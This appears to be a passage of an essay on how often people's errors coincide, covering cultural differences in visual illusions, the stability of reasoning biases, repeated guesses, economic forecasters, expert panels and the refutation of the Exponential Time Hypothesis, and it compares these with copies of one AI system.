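- Guppies that had learned to swim toward the longer of two lines for food chose the one that looks longer to people. They had grown up in a tank with gravel and plants, where they could never have seen the outside corner of a building.
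- Measurements of natural landscapes show that shapes like the outward-finned line tend to come from longer objects. Adding scenes with buildings makes no difference.
- The illusion survives when curves or dots replace the straight lines.
- People also feel it when they trace raised lines with a finger, including people who have been blind from birth.
- Nine children in India, blind from birth or soon after because of cataracts, all saw the illusion within hours of their first clear sight.

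Henrich and colleagues objected in 2022 that the study of the nine children was tiny, used a crude measure, and did not establish how much the children could see before the operation. Amir and Firestone reply that the probability of getting nine out of nine by chance is only 1 in 512, and that faint impressions of light and shadow could not teach anyone the geometry of a room.

They also reexamined Segall's data. The San and the Zulu were the only non-Western groups who lived mainly in round houses, yet the Zulu were slightly more susceptible to the illusion than average. The Bété of Ivory Coast had rectangular houses, doors and windows, and were among the least susceptible. Segall's team excluded participants whose answers looked confused, sometimes more than half of a sample. Without these exclusions, the Zulu results would have been much closer to those of the Westerners. One tester admitted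 to an urge to correct unexpected answers. Other researchers had found the opposite pattern. In 1905 W.H.R. Rivers reported that the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in the Indian jungle, saw a stronger illusion than English people did.

Together, these findings are strong evidence that people do not need a carpentered world to see the illusion. They are weaker evidence that the illusion is equally strong everywhere, because experience can still strengthen or weaken an innate tendency. The old data are too unreliable to show whether its strength varies.

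This dispute hardly matters for a group that averages its members' judgments. Even in Segall's results, the illusion ranged from strong in some societies to almost absent in others, and no society saw it in reverse, so adding San members to an American panel would have reduced the average error without cancelling it. The dispute matters more for a group that needs only one person to notice a mistake. If the San really saw the lines as equal, one of them could have told the Americans so, although the Americans could also have found this out with a ruler.

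### What people notice first

In *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) answer Amir and Firestone with new experiments on other illusions. They compared people in Britain and the United States with people in a growing Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages, and report "profound differences in visual processing". Some of these differences involve effects that psychologists had assumed to be universal, such as the café wall illusion, in which parallel lines appear to slant.

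The Coffer illusion is a pattern in which people can see either rectangles or circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97% of British and American participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of Himba people from traditional villages saw only circles or saw them first. The groups lean in opposite directions, and the difference is larger than any found in the gambling experiments. But both shapes are in the picture, so neither group is making an error that averaging their answers could cancel.

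A mixed group would still have an advantage if its task were to list everything in the picture. According to blue News (2025), 81% of the British and American participants saw only rectangles, compared with fewer than 2% of the villagers. If the other 19% of the British and Americans also saw circles, a random group of ten would have an 88% chance of including someone who did. A single villager would have about a 98% chance of seeing them. Adding a villager to a British or American group would therefore help far more than adding another person from the same background, but a fairly large group of similar people would usually notice the circles anyway.

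The cause of the difference is uncertain. The Himba traditionally live in round huts, which fits the idea that people see the shapes they grew up with, but Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* cautions that researchers would need more evidence to conclude that the buildings are the cause. It also reports that the psychologist Michael Frank and his team compared Chinese and American participants and found no strong difference in the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller when large circles surround it. When describing a picture they had just seen, however, the Chinese participants said more about the background and the Americans more about the objects in front. As with the Coffer illusion, this kind of difference could help a group notice more, since one member may mention a detail that another leaves out.

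The Ebbinghaus illusion does vary between other populations. In a study of 336 people in Britain and Namibia, *Effects of Culture and the Urban Environment* found that the illusion was weaker in remote Himba villages than in Britain, and that village children did not show it until the age of nine or ten. Children in the nearest Namibian town saw a stronger illusion than the village children, whereas participants from China and the United States did not clearly differ. Nationality may therefore be a poor guide to how differently people see. Universities, courts and companies recruit mostly from towns and from people with years of schooling, so even an international staff may include little of the variation between cities and remote villages.

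## How stably individuals differ in the way they reason

In the gambling experiments across 30 countries, most of the variation in attitudes to risk was between students in the same country, so a group may be able to find members who reason differently without recruiting abroad. But those differences must last to help correct errors. If a planner's optimism today has no connection with her optimism next month, it is noise, and her team could reduce it just as well by asking her again as by asking a colleague. People also have to make different mistakes, because a colleague who makes all of the planner's mistakes and a few more cannot correct her.

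### Who gives the tempting answer

Psychologists studying biases long concentrated on the average participant. In the late 1990s Keith Stanovich and Richard West began to study how individuals differed. They gave the same students many classic reasoning problems, then checked whether those who did well on one problem also did well on the others and on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. One problem asks whether roses must be living things, given that all living things need water and that roses need water. The conclusion doesn't follow, but many students accept the argument because they know the conclusion is true.

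Stanovich and West tested whether well-known reasoning errors were careless slips, or whether experimenters were judging people by the wrong standard, as some critics had argued. Students who avoided one error tended to avoid others, which random slips would not explain. Students with higher SAT scores also gave the textbook answer to many of the problems more often. In 2008, however, Stanovich and West reported that several biases were almost unrelated to SAT scores, including anchoring, some framing effects and the tendency to judge evidence by whether it favours one's own side. They argued that reasoning ability helps only people who notice that there is a tempting answer to resist. Their samples may understate the role of ability, because students at one university have a fairly narrow range of scores.

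The *cognitive reflection test*, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, measures whether people resist tempting wrong answers. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Frederick gave the three-question test to about 3,400 people, mostly American students. A third got every question wrong, and 17% got all three right.

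People differ on this test, but nearly everyone who gets the bat-and-ball problem wrong answers 10 cents instead of the correct 5. The average of a hundred answers would therefore be between 5 and 10 cents, and a vote would pick the more common answer. A reflective member helps most in a group that listens to explanations, since anyone can check the arithmetic in a few seconds.

### Why a difference in ability is not enough

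Suppose Ann and Ben try ten problems that run from easy to hard. If they differ only in ability, Ann might solve the easiest eight and Ben the easiest six. Ben then adds nothing, because Ann has solved every problem he has. But if Ben's six include the two Ann missed, together they solve all ten. Ben scores six in both cases, so his score alone doesn't show whether he can solve problems that Ann misses.

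The correlation between their errors is 0.61 in the first case and −0.41 in the second. The first is below 1 only because Ben makes extra mistakes. A study that finds imperfectly correlated errors in a human group may therefore have found only that some members are worse than others, not that the group has useful diversity.

Ben might solve a hard problem by luck. But if he and Ann differ only in ability, Ann has a better chance on every problem, so a second independent attempt by Ann is more likely to succeed than a first attempt by Ben. By the same reasoning, many copies of the best solver would do better than an equally large human group whose members differed from that solver only in being less able.

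### The same people years later

Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, tested 146 Americans at the age of 19 and again at 30. The participants came from a long-running study of drug abuse, which had recruited many of them because their fathers had a history of it. *Decision-making competence* is the ability to follow the rules of rational choice, and the researchers measured it with six tasks. Participants had to:

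- give consistent answers to questions with different wording
- ignore money already spent on a failing plan
- choose the product that a stated rule selects
- judge how much they knew
- give probabilities that fit together
- estimate how many of their peers would sometimes approve of things like stealing.

Overall scores at ages 19 and 30 had a correlation of 0.50. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone in the top half at 19 had about a two-in-three chance of being in the top half at 30. After the researchers controlled for cognitive ability, the correlation fell to 0.33.

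Scores on most of the separate tasks were much less stable. Over the 11 years, the correlation was 0.55 for applying a stated rule, 0.29 for estimating social norms, and only 0.18 for ignoring past spending and 0.17 for resisting framing. For the other two tasks it was indistinguishable from zero. The task with the most stable scores was also the most like an ordinary ability test. In one question, participants had to use a table to pick the Blu-ray player with the highest average rating.

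Poor measurement explains some of this instability. At 19, participants answered only two questions about past spending, and their answers to the two were weakly correlated. Such a short test can't predict much, even if people never change.

In *Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable*, Stango and Zinman (2020) tried to separate real change from poor measurement. They tested 845 American adults for 25 biases in 2014 and again in 2017. On average, 73% of people got the same result both times, either biased or unbiased. Some biases are so common that chance alone would produce much of this agreement. If 82% of people show a bias in each round, about 70% will get the same result twice even if their two results are unrelated. The correlation between people's ranks in the two rounds, a more informative measure, averaged 0.33.

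People with one bias are somewhat more likely to have others, and Stango and Zinman used this to correct for noise in the tests. The noise in one test should be unrelated to the noise in the rest, so the part of a person's score that her other biases predict should be largely free of noise. When the researchers estimated stability from this part alone, the average correlation rose from 0.33 to about 0.80. If both figures are right, only about 40% (0.33 divided by 0.80) of the variation in a typical bias score reflects real differences between people.

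The corrected figure may overstate how stable any single bias is. The method measures the stability of what a bias shares with other biases, which could last longer than the rest, especially if some of it is general ability. But there was little sign that biases changed with people's circumstances, since they were hardly more stable in people whose finances, household or well-being had stayed the same than in others.

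### One weakness or many

A *general factor* is psychologists' term for a trait that affects performance on every test in a set, and the usual example is general intelligence. If a single trait, low intelligence, made people biased, they would differ as Ann and Ben did in the first case, and mixing them would do little to correct errors.

Parker and colleagues found that a single factor described their six tasks well at both ages. Stango and Zinman needed eight factors in *We are all Behavioral, More or Less* (2020), which examined 17 biases along with cognitive skills, personality, patience and attitudes to risk in their panel of 845 people. Only one of the eight mainly reflected cognitive skills, and it also covered mistakes in arithmetic and overconfidence. Others covered impatience, attitudes to risk, and inconsistent choices. The published version of the paper covers fewer measures and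 has four behavioural factors.

The two teams drew different conclusions from similar data. The average correlation was 0.13 both between pairs of tasks in Parker and colleagues' new sample of 19-year-olds and between pairs of biases in Stango and Zinman's data. If every pair of 17 biases had that correlation, the best single score would explain about 18% of the variation. So people seem to have a weak general tendency toward bias, but most of the variation is either specific to particular biases or noise. Parker and colleagues also leave open the possibility of several factors, but six tasks are probably too few to identify them.

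Their scoring also does not capture some differences that would matter to a group. Someone whose confidence exceeds her accuracy by 20 percentage points gets the same score as someone whose confidence falls 20 points short, although their errors run in opposite directions and could cancel.

Intelligence explains part of the general tendency but apparently not all of it, since the 11-year correlation fell but did not disappear when Parker and colleagues controlled for cognitive ability. Stango and Zinman found an average correlation of −0.25 between cognitive skills and biases, so more skilled people tended to be less biased. But they were more averse to losses and to gambles with unknown odds. A committee chosen only for intelligence might therefore turn down good bets that less intelligent people would have accepted. Biases also varied more among the most educated people than between the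 most and least educated.

The median person in the panel had 10 of the 17 biases. If biases were distributed at random, there would be a 41% chance that a given colleague lacked a bias that one member had, and an 88% chance that at least one of four colleagues lacked it. Some biases are so common that everyone in a small group would probably have them. The appendix to *Behavioral Biases Are Temporally Stable* reports that 96% of people made choices about simulated investments that were inconsistent or clearly inferior to an available alternative. Only 15% of groups of four would include someone who had not.

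Some people also err in opposite directions on the same task. In an experiment described in the appendix, participants divided money between an earlier and a later date. About 26% were more impatient when the earlier date was today than when it was five weeks away, which is the bias economists usually expect, while 36% were less impatient. These errors would partly cancel in a mixed group, but most were small, and the shares fell to 3% and 5% when the researchers counted only differences of more than 20 percentage points. Careless answers would also produce errors in both directions, and 41% of participants saved less at least once when the return on saving was higher.

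Attitudes to certainty give better evidence that people's biases really differ in direction. In a pair of gambling tasks, 77% of participants gave a certain payment more weight than expected utility theory does, and 23% gave it less. At the 20-point threshold, the shares were 42% and 7%. A random group would still tend to overvalue certainty, but one of its members might well undervalue it.

### What twins add

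Genetic differences could keep people's biases different even if everyone had the same schooling. To estimate how much genes matter, researchers compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes. For example, if a bias has a correlation of 0.30 between identical twins and 0.15 between fraternal twins, genes account for twice the difference, or 30% of the variation. The shared home then explains none of the variation, so the other 70% comes from individual experience and measurement error.

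The economist David Cesarini and his colleagues surveyed more than 11,000 Swedish twins and found that several biases were moderately heritable, while shared upbringing explained little. The biases included loss aversion and the *conjunction fallacy*, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. *Problem Solving* (2014), a newspaper column about Cesarini's work, describes how he tested for *default bias*, the tendency to stick with whatever is already in place. After Sweden ended its telephone and electricity monopolies, he asked people whether they had switched providers. About half had not, though some of them may have been happy with the service.

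In *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior* (2015), Shikishima, Hiraishi and colleagues gave 1,199 Japanese twins a pair of questions from the economist Maurice Allais. People first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Under expected utility theory, anyone who takes the certain million should also take the 11% chance, but many people don't. Genes explained about a third of the variation in answers, and shared upbringing explained none. But the test was noisy, as only 68% of the 174 participants who answered again four months later gave the same pair of answers.

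Some of this inherited variation is in ability. Shikishima and colleagues found that people with higher general intelligence made choices more consistent with expected utility theory, and that largely the same genes explained both. They add that three of the biases in the Swedish study, including the tendency to trust small samples too much, were also linked to cognitive ability through shared genes. To the extent that inherited differences are in ability, they make some members of a group better reasoners than others without leading them to make different kinds of mistakes.

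Experience can weaken an inherited bias. *The genetics of investment biases* (Cronqvist and Siegel, 2014) attributes to genes up to 45% of the variation in biases such as excessive trading that remains after accounting for investors' other characteristics. But the genetic influence was weaker among people who had worked in finance. Upbringing matters more for some traits than for others. The economist Nathan Kettlewell and co-authors found that family environment affected people's patience more than twice as much as their attitudes to risk.

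Identical twins are much less alike than copies of one AI system. If genes explain 30% of the variation in a bias and upbringing explains none, the correlation between identical twins is 0.30. Twins start with the same genes but go on to learn different things, whereas AI copies share everything their model learned in training. A closer human comparison to AI copies is one person answering the same question twice.

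### One person asked twice

In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked them to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was usually more accurate than either guess alone, an effect researchers call the *wisdom of the inner crowd*. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as a guess from someone else, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much.

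The usual explanation is that people have a range of plausible values in mind and report one of them, much as the software that runs a language model samples one answer from many. But averaging in a second guess helps only if that guess moves in the right direction and not too far. If the truth is 50 and the first guess is 45, the average is closer to the truth than the first guess only when the second guess is between 45 and 65.

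Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, found that the benefit of averaging a person's two guesses depends on how the person arrives at the second. In nine experiments with 8,465 people, they asked some participants to decide whether their first guess was too high or too low before guessing again. These participants more often moved to a more extreme number on the same side. This helped when the true answer was extreme, but for most questions it reduced the benefit, and sometimes it made the average worse than the first guess.

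The largest study, *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018), analysed 1.2 million guesses from competitions at a Dutch casino chain. People guessed the number of small objects in a container shaped like a champagne glass. Each year from 2013 to 2015, the people with the closest guesses shared €100,000. About 60,000 people a year guessed more than once.

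The researchers divided each error into three parts. Shared bias is the same for everyone. Personal bias, with variance τ², differs between people but stays the same each time a person guesses. Noise, with variance σ², changes with every guess. Averaging unlimited guesses by one person removes the noise but leaves the personal bias, so the remaining variance is τ². Averaging one guess from each of T people reduces both, leaving (τ² + σ²)/T. Neither method removes shared bias. The two are equally accurate when

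T = 1 + σ²/τ²

In the casino data, averaging unlimited guesses from one person would be as accurate as averaging single guesses from between 1.59 and 2.06 people. Some of this benefit came from people learning as they guessed, and without that learning the figure fell to between 1.46 and 1.57. The variance of personal bias was therefore about twice that of the noise in each person's guesses. Leaving shared bias aside, averaging unlimited guesses from one player would remove about a third of the expected squared error of a single guess, compared with 90% for averaging one guess from each of ten players.

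The correlation between a person's two guesses was above 0.8 when they entered both at once, but about 0.5 when they entered them several weeks apart. An earlier replication of Vul and Pashler's study found no benefit from waiting, but the casino data showed one in all three years. The players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed from the rest. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that even if a person could wait long enough to forget all earlier guesses, averaging unlimited guesses from that person would be only as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.75 to 1.99 people.

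*Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, describes a survey of nearly 7,000 readers in which second guesses did even worse. Readers estimated the distance between Paris and Moscow with an average error of 918 km. Averaging a reader's own two guesses reduced the error to 916 km, while averaging guesses from two different readers reduced it to 714 km. With another method of averaging, including a reader's own second guess increased the error. These results come from only one question, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between them.

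### From second guesses to different minds

The gap between the inner and outer crowds shows how much variety is lost when one person's guesses replace those of many people. In the casino data, about two thirds of the variation between guesses came from differences between players. Allowing for memory reduces this to 50–57%, because some of what looks like personal bias is a player repeating a number she remembers. Players may also have spread their guesses to improve their chances of winning, which would make each player's guesses more varied than her beliefs.

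Some of the remaining differences may not come from different ways of thinking. Each competition had only one container, so a player's bias might be a mistake about that container rather than a lasting habit of overestimating. Players could also talk to one another, and two people who had heard different rumours would differ even if they reasoned identically. On the other hand, the players all saw the same container, and Van Dolder and van den Assem expect people to differ more in many real decisions, where they have other reasons to disagree.

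The players also shared some biases. The geometric mean of their guesses, which gives less weight to enormous ones, was 19% too low in 2013, 32% too low in 2014 and 86% too high in 2015. In 2015 it was more accurate than only about half of the individual guesses.

AI copies that start afresh have no memory of one another's answers, so the better comparison is with the estimates for people who have forgotten their earlier guesses. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a million copies are worth only two people. Even these estimates depend on how σ² compares with τ² for people guessing the contents of a container. A model that always gives the same answer gains nothing from repetition, while one whose answers scatter widely around the truth could gain a great deal.

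The casino players also all guessed from the same view, but copies do not have to. People's second guesses improve when they have a new starting point. Gaertig and Simmons describe earlier experiments in which Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. This made averaging the two estimates more useful. A developer can give similar instructions to a second copy.

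The figure of two people applies when the person making unlimited guesses is about as accurate as the others, but a model may be more accurate than any of them. If a model's lasting error about the casino container were a third as large as a typical player's, the square of that error would be a ninth as large. The average of unlimited answers from that model would then be as accurate as the average of 13 or 14 players, given the two-to-one ratio of personal bias to noise and ignoring the players' shared bias.

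## Mistakes that experts with the same training make together

The casino players had little in common, but most institutions choose members with similar training. A central bank hires people who have studied economics and read the same journals, and a nuclear regulator hires engineers who have a similarly shared background. Their training makes each of them more accurate than an untrained person, but it may also lead them to make the same mistakes.

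### What forty economists add to one

The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected American economists' quarterly predictions of growth, inflation and other figures since 1968. About 40 economists have taken part each quarter since 1990, and the average forecaster stays for 15 quarters. Diebold and colleagues used the forecasts from late 1968 to mid-2023 to measure what each extra economist adds. For every quarter they drew a random group of a given size and averaged its members' errors, then calculated the group's squared error over the whole period. They repeated this 30,000 times for each group size.

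| | Growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, one quarter ahead | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Error correlation, two to four quarters ahead | 0.83–0.84 | 0.63–0.65 |
| Squared error of 5 forecasters' average, relative to one (one quarter ahead) | 84% | 66% |
| Squared error of 15 forecasters' average, relative to one (one quarter ahead) | 82% | 61% |
| Effective number of judges among 40 (one quarter ahead) | 1.2 | 1.7 |

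The last row applies the formula for the effective number of judges to these correlations. Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first five to ten forecasters. Whatever the correlation, the reduction in squared error from adding an eleventh forecaster is only 1.8% of the reduction from adding the second.

Replacing the panel with 40 identical copies of one typical forecaster would raise squared error by about 24% for growth and 69% for inflation. An AI model more accurate than the typical economist by those margins could therefore match the panel without any diversity.

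Diebold and colleagues suggest that growth forecasts are more alike than inflation forecasts because a simple rule that extrapolates from recent growth is hard to beat, whereas inflation requires a wider set of models. In their closer look at ten forecasters from 2010 to 2019, the covariance between every pair's growth errors was within 10% of the median, so the forecasters were almost interchangeable. The pairs differed much more for inflation. Some of this variation may come from weak forecasters rather than from cognitive diversity. The least accurate of the ten had an error variance for inflation about three times the median, and such a forecaster lowers the group's average correlation even without knowing anything the others don't.

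Averaging forecasts of other economic figures brings similarly modest gains. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, used the same survey to compare 15,455 sets of forecasts covering 20 indicators. The panel's average was wrong by 20%, compared with about 22% for a forecaster picked at random and 31% for a standard statistical method. The economists clearly knew something that the statistical method didn't capture, but they mostly knew the same things as each other. The most accurate forecaster in each set was wrong by only 15% on average, but with about 35 people guessing, one will often come close by luck.

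### Surprises and shared mistakes

Much of the 0.80 correlation for growth could come from common shocks. The pandemic is an extreme example. In the spring of 2020 American output fell at an annual rate of about 30%, so a forecaster who had expected growth of 2% that quarter was off by about 32 percentage points. Few people would blame that error on economists' training, yet it alone accounts for about a quarter of the average squared error for growth over the roughly 220 quarters in the study.

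The way errors grow with the forecast horizon also points to common shocks. The average squared error of growth forecasts rises from 18.6 at one quarter ahead to 23.3 at four quarters ahead, and estimates by Diebold and colleagues imply that about 95% of this increase is common to all the forecasters. We would expect this if a longer horizon mainly leaves more time for surprises. But most of the common error is already present at one quarter ahead, and comparing horizons cannot show how much of that error was avoidable.

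Some of the correlation between forecasters' errors comes from constant bias. Diebold and colleagues multiply the errors together without first subtracting each person's average error, so a tendency to be wrong in one direction every quarter raises the correlations. Harvey and Newbold (2000), in *Properties of Macroeconomic Forecast Errors*, measured this tendency in forecasts of consumer prices from 1981 to 1997. The typical forecaster's errors averaged 0.5 percentage points in one direction for forecasts one quarter ahead and 0.9 points for those four quarters ahead. The panel's average forecast was off by almost the same amounts, so averaging had not removed the bias.

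But individual errors had a standard deviation of two to three points, so the constant bias made up only about 3% to 17% of the squared error. This is far too little to explain a correlation of 0.58. A larger bias could still be hidden in these data if it changed direction with the economy, for example if forecasters were too optimistic before recessions and too pessimistic before booms.

### The recession record

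*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It counted any year in which output fell as a recession and found 153 of them, or 12% of the years in the sample. The table shows how the average private-sector forecast did as each recession approached.

| Date of forecast | Recessions missed, out of 153 | Average over-optimism about growth (percentage points) |
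|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 5.9 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 4.8 |
| April of the recession year | 69 | 2.0 |
| October of the recession year | 35 | 0.4 |

Economists seldom made the opposite mistake of predicting a recession that did not happen. In April of the year before, they predicted a recession for only eight of the 1,153 years when output did not fall.

Official forecasters did no better than private ones. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) missed 147 of the 153 recessions at the earliest forecast date, and its errors across all years correlated above 0.9 with the private sector's. A finance ministry that checks its bank's forecast against the IMF's would therefore learn very little from finding that they agree. BNN Bloomberg (2019) quotes the economist Brigden, who found that since 1988 the IMF had never predicted a recession in a developed economy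 more than a few months ahead.

These figures make economists look worse than they are. Forty of the 153 recessions happened in 2009, during the same global crisis, so the 153 cases are not all separate failures. Failing to predict a recession a year ahead is also not always a mistake. If recessions happen 12% of the time, and an economist sees signs that raise the chance to 30%, her best single forecast is probably still growth. A perfectly rational panel would therefore fail to predict most recessions. To identify a shared mistake, researchers have to show that forecasters neglected information available to them.

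An and colleagues looked for such neglect in how economists revise their forecasts. A forecaster who uses all the available information changes her forecast only when there is news, which is by definition unpredictable, so one revision should not predict the next. But for each percentage point the average private forecast moved between October and April, it tended to move another 0.35 points in the same direction by the following October. For the IMF, the figure was 0.21. Economists could therefore have made part of the later change six months earlier. The calculation accounted for only 18% of the variation in the later private revisions, however, so most of the later change could well have been a response to real news.

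A group can revise its forecasts too slowly even when every member reasons well. Suppose one economist notices falling factory orders, another notices unpaid loans, and a third notices neither. Each may revise sensibly, but the average of their forecasts will move less than it would if all three knew about both signs. Sharing what they know might correct this mistake, even if all three had identical training. The same is true of copies of one AI system that have read different files.

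When An and colleagues excluded recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, the forecasts looked much the same, so sudden crises cannot fully explain why economists missed recessions. Economists also underestimated booms. Even in December of a boom year, their forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. An and colleagues think this fits the view that economic models cannot generate large departures from normal growth. If so, economists acquire a shared bias from their tools. But forecasts will always look too moderate in a sample of extreme years, because unpredictable events helped make those years extreme.

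A shared mistake can also help cause the event that later looks like a shock. Beaudry and Willems (2018), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, found that recessions and fiscal problems were more likely in countries where earlier growth forecasts had been too optimistic. One plausible reason is that governments and households borrow more when they expect to be richer. If so, a forecaster who blames a recession for her error may have cause and effect reversed.

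In a more recent case, economists' forecasts were too pessimistic. In October 2022, economists in a Wall Street Journal survey put the average probability of an American recession within a year at 63%, up from 49% in July. They expected output to shrink slightly in the first half of 2023, but it grew at an annual rate of more than 2%. This one case doesn't prove that they were wrong to worry, because an event with a probability of 63% fails to happen more than a third of the time.

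### Panels of technical experts

Regulators and companies often need numbers that nobody has measured, such as how far a radioactive cloud would spread after an accident. In *structured elicitation*, experts each estimate these numbers and give a range of uncertainty for each estimate. They also answer test questions whose answers the organisers know, so the organisers can measure how much the experts err together.

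Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, examined 28 expert panels from studies by Delft University of Technology. They recorded whether each expert's estimate was above or below the true value, then tested whether experts on the same panel fell on the same side more often than independent judges would. They rejected independence in about half the panels, and remarked that many people would have expected more dependence.

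The researchers' own data suggest that the true share is higher. They rejected independence in 11 of the 12 panels tested on at least 15 questions, but in only one of the 14 panels tested on fewer. A short test can easily miss a real correlation, so the panels in which they did not reject independence may have answered too few questions to reveal one.

Dependence varied between panels. The average correlation was 0.55 among eight experts on how radioactive material spreads through the air, and 0.32 among five managers of Dutch property investments who predicted office rents. These figures reflect only whether each expert guessed too high or too low, and ignore the size of the errors. If the errors followed bell curves centred on the truth, the correlations between their actual values would be roughly 0.76 and 0.48. By the same formula as before, the eight dispersion experts would then be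 worth about 1.3 independent ones, and the five property managers about 1.7.

On 10 of the 23 questions, all eight dispersion experts were on the same side of the truth. Independent experts with the same individual tendencies would do that on fewer than one question in 23. Each expert also answered too low more often than too high. The correlation of 0.55 leaves out this shared tendency, so it understates how much the experts had in common. But a common shock, such as an unusual measurement, could also have put every expert on the same side.

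An organisation that knows its experts' errors are correlated might try to correct for this mathematically. Kallen and Cooke tried one such method on the dispersion panel. Its uncertainty ranges were far too narrow, and it scored 0.0001 out of 1 for how well they fitted the true values. Weighting all the experts equally scored 0.15, and giving more weight to experts who had done well on the test questions scored 0.36 or 0.9, depending on the version. In the property panel, the best weighted combination was no better than the best single expert. Two panels are too few to show which method is best, but they suggest that it is easier to find out which experts are accurate than to correct for the mistakes they share.

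### Where the similarity comes from

Experts could resemble one another because a small share of universities trains most of them. In 2022 Hunter Wapman and colleagues published a study of professors at American universities that award doctorates. About 80% of those with American doctorates had earned them at only 20% of the universities, and five universities had trained roughly one in eight. Most professors also worked at a less prestigious university than the one that trained them, so methods can spread from a few leading departments to the rest.

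This is evidence that shared mistakes could spread in this way, but it doesn't show that experts make them. Even with this concentration, two professors picked at random would seldom have studied at the same university. Whatever they have in common must come mostly from textbooks, journals and methods that nearly every department uses, so an institution that recruits from ten universities instead of two may gain little diversity.

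Career concerns can also keep experts' forecasts close together. An and colleagues mention that a forecaster may lose more reputation by wrongly predicting a recession than she gains by correctly predicting one, though they do not test this. The evidence from stock analysts, who predict companies' profits, is better. In 2000, Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after a bold forecast, even when their forecasts were equally accurate. The inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus.

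Incentives can also push forecasters away from the consensus. In 1999 David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum found that economists at independent forecasting firms, who have the most to gain from publicity, strayed furthest from it. This made the forecasts more varied but not more accurate.

If experts conceal their doubts to protect their careers, their published forecasts will be more alike than their beliefs, and the group cannot use its members' differences of opinion. Changing how the experts are rewarded could then improve the group's judgment without replacing anyone, but it would not correct a mistake that all of them had learned from the same textbook.

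### A conjecture that most specialists believed

Shared mistakes are hard to separate from bad luck in economics, but not in mathematics, where no unforeseen event can make a statement false. In October 2026, AI refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which computer scientists had relied on for almost 30 years.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle about a row of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of them is in its stated position. The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so each extra switch doubles the number. Clever methods avoid trying every setting, but for all the methods known in 1999, the time they took still grew exponentially with n. That year Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan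 Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. ETH states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2 to the power cn, for some fixed number c greater than zero.

Many other results depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). If ETH is true, for instance, no algorithm can find a group of k mutually connected points in a network much faster than by trying every possible group. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the algorithm in OpenAI's proof, whose running time is roughly 2 to the power n log log n/√(log n). This exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to make ETH false. The results that assumed ETH have lost their support, but they may still be true for other reasons.

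Two related beliefs were overturned in the same month. One was that no algorithm could solve 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers, in substantially fewer than n² steps. The other was a similar claim about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch printed a text from about two years earlier in which he had called these two conjectures and a third, ETH, "widely believed". His first reason was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. He added that this was "not mathematical evidence", and that the rest was just his opinion.

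Some specialists had been more doubtful. In 2019 Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a list of estimates that gave ETH about a 70% chance of being true, but gave a stronger version, which many papers also assumed, only about 25%. In 2016 Moshe Vardi, then the editor of a leading computing magazine, published a letter titled "The Moral Hazard of Complexity-Theoretic Assumptions". Lipton (2016) discussed the letter at the time in *waves hazards and guesses*. Aaronson notes in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* that Lipton was publicly agnostic about whether P equals NP, a more famous question about the same kind of puzzle.

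Williams also criticised weak arguments for the majority's view. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) rejected a published purported proof that such puzzles need exponential time, because it made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. They did not predict that its conclusion would turn out to be false.

The field therefore had open dissent, and its papers usually stated their results in the form "if ETH is true". Williams thought there was a substantial chance that ETH was false, but no one had found an algorithm that refuted it.

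A thousand failed attempts to break a conjecture are strong evidence for it if they use a thousand different approaches, but much weaker evidence if most of the people involved learned the same techniques, because their failures are then correlated. Gasarch's first reason for believing the conjectures has this weakness. Treating the agreement of many copies of one AI system as many separate confirmations is the same mistake.

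It is less clear that common training caused the failures. The algorithm may have been very hard to find, and a group with more varied training might have missed it too. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) gave another a month later. These proofs suggest that people could have come up with the necessary ideas, but simplifying a proof is much easier than finding one, especially for people who had spent years expecting the opposite result.

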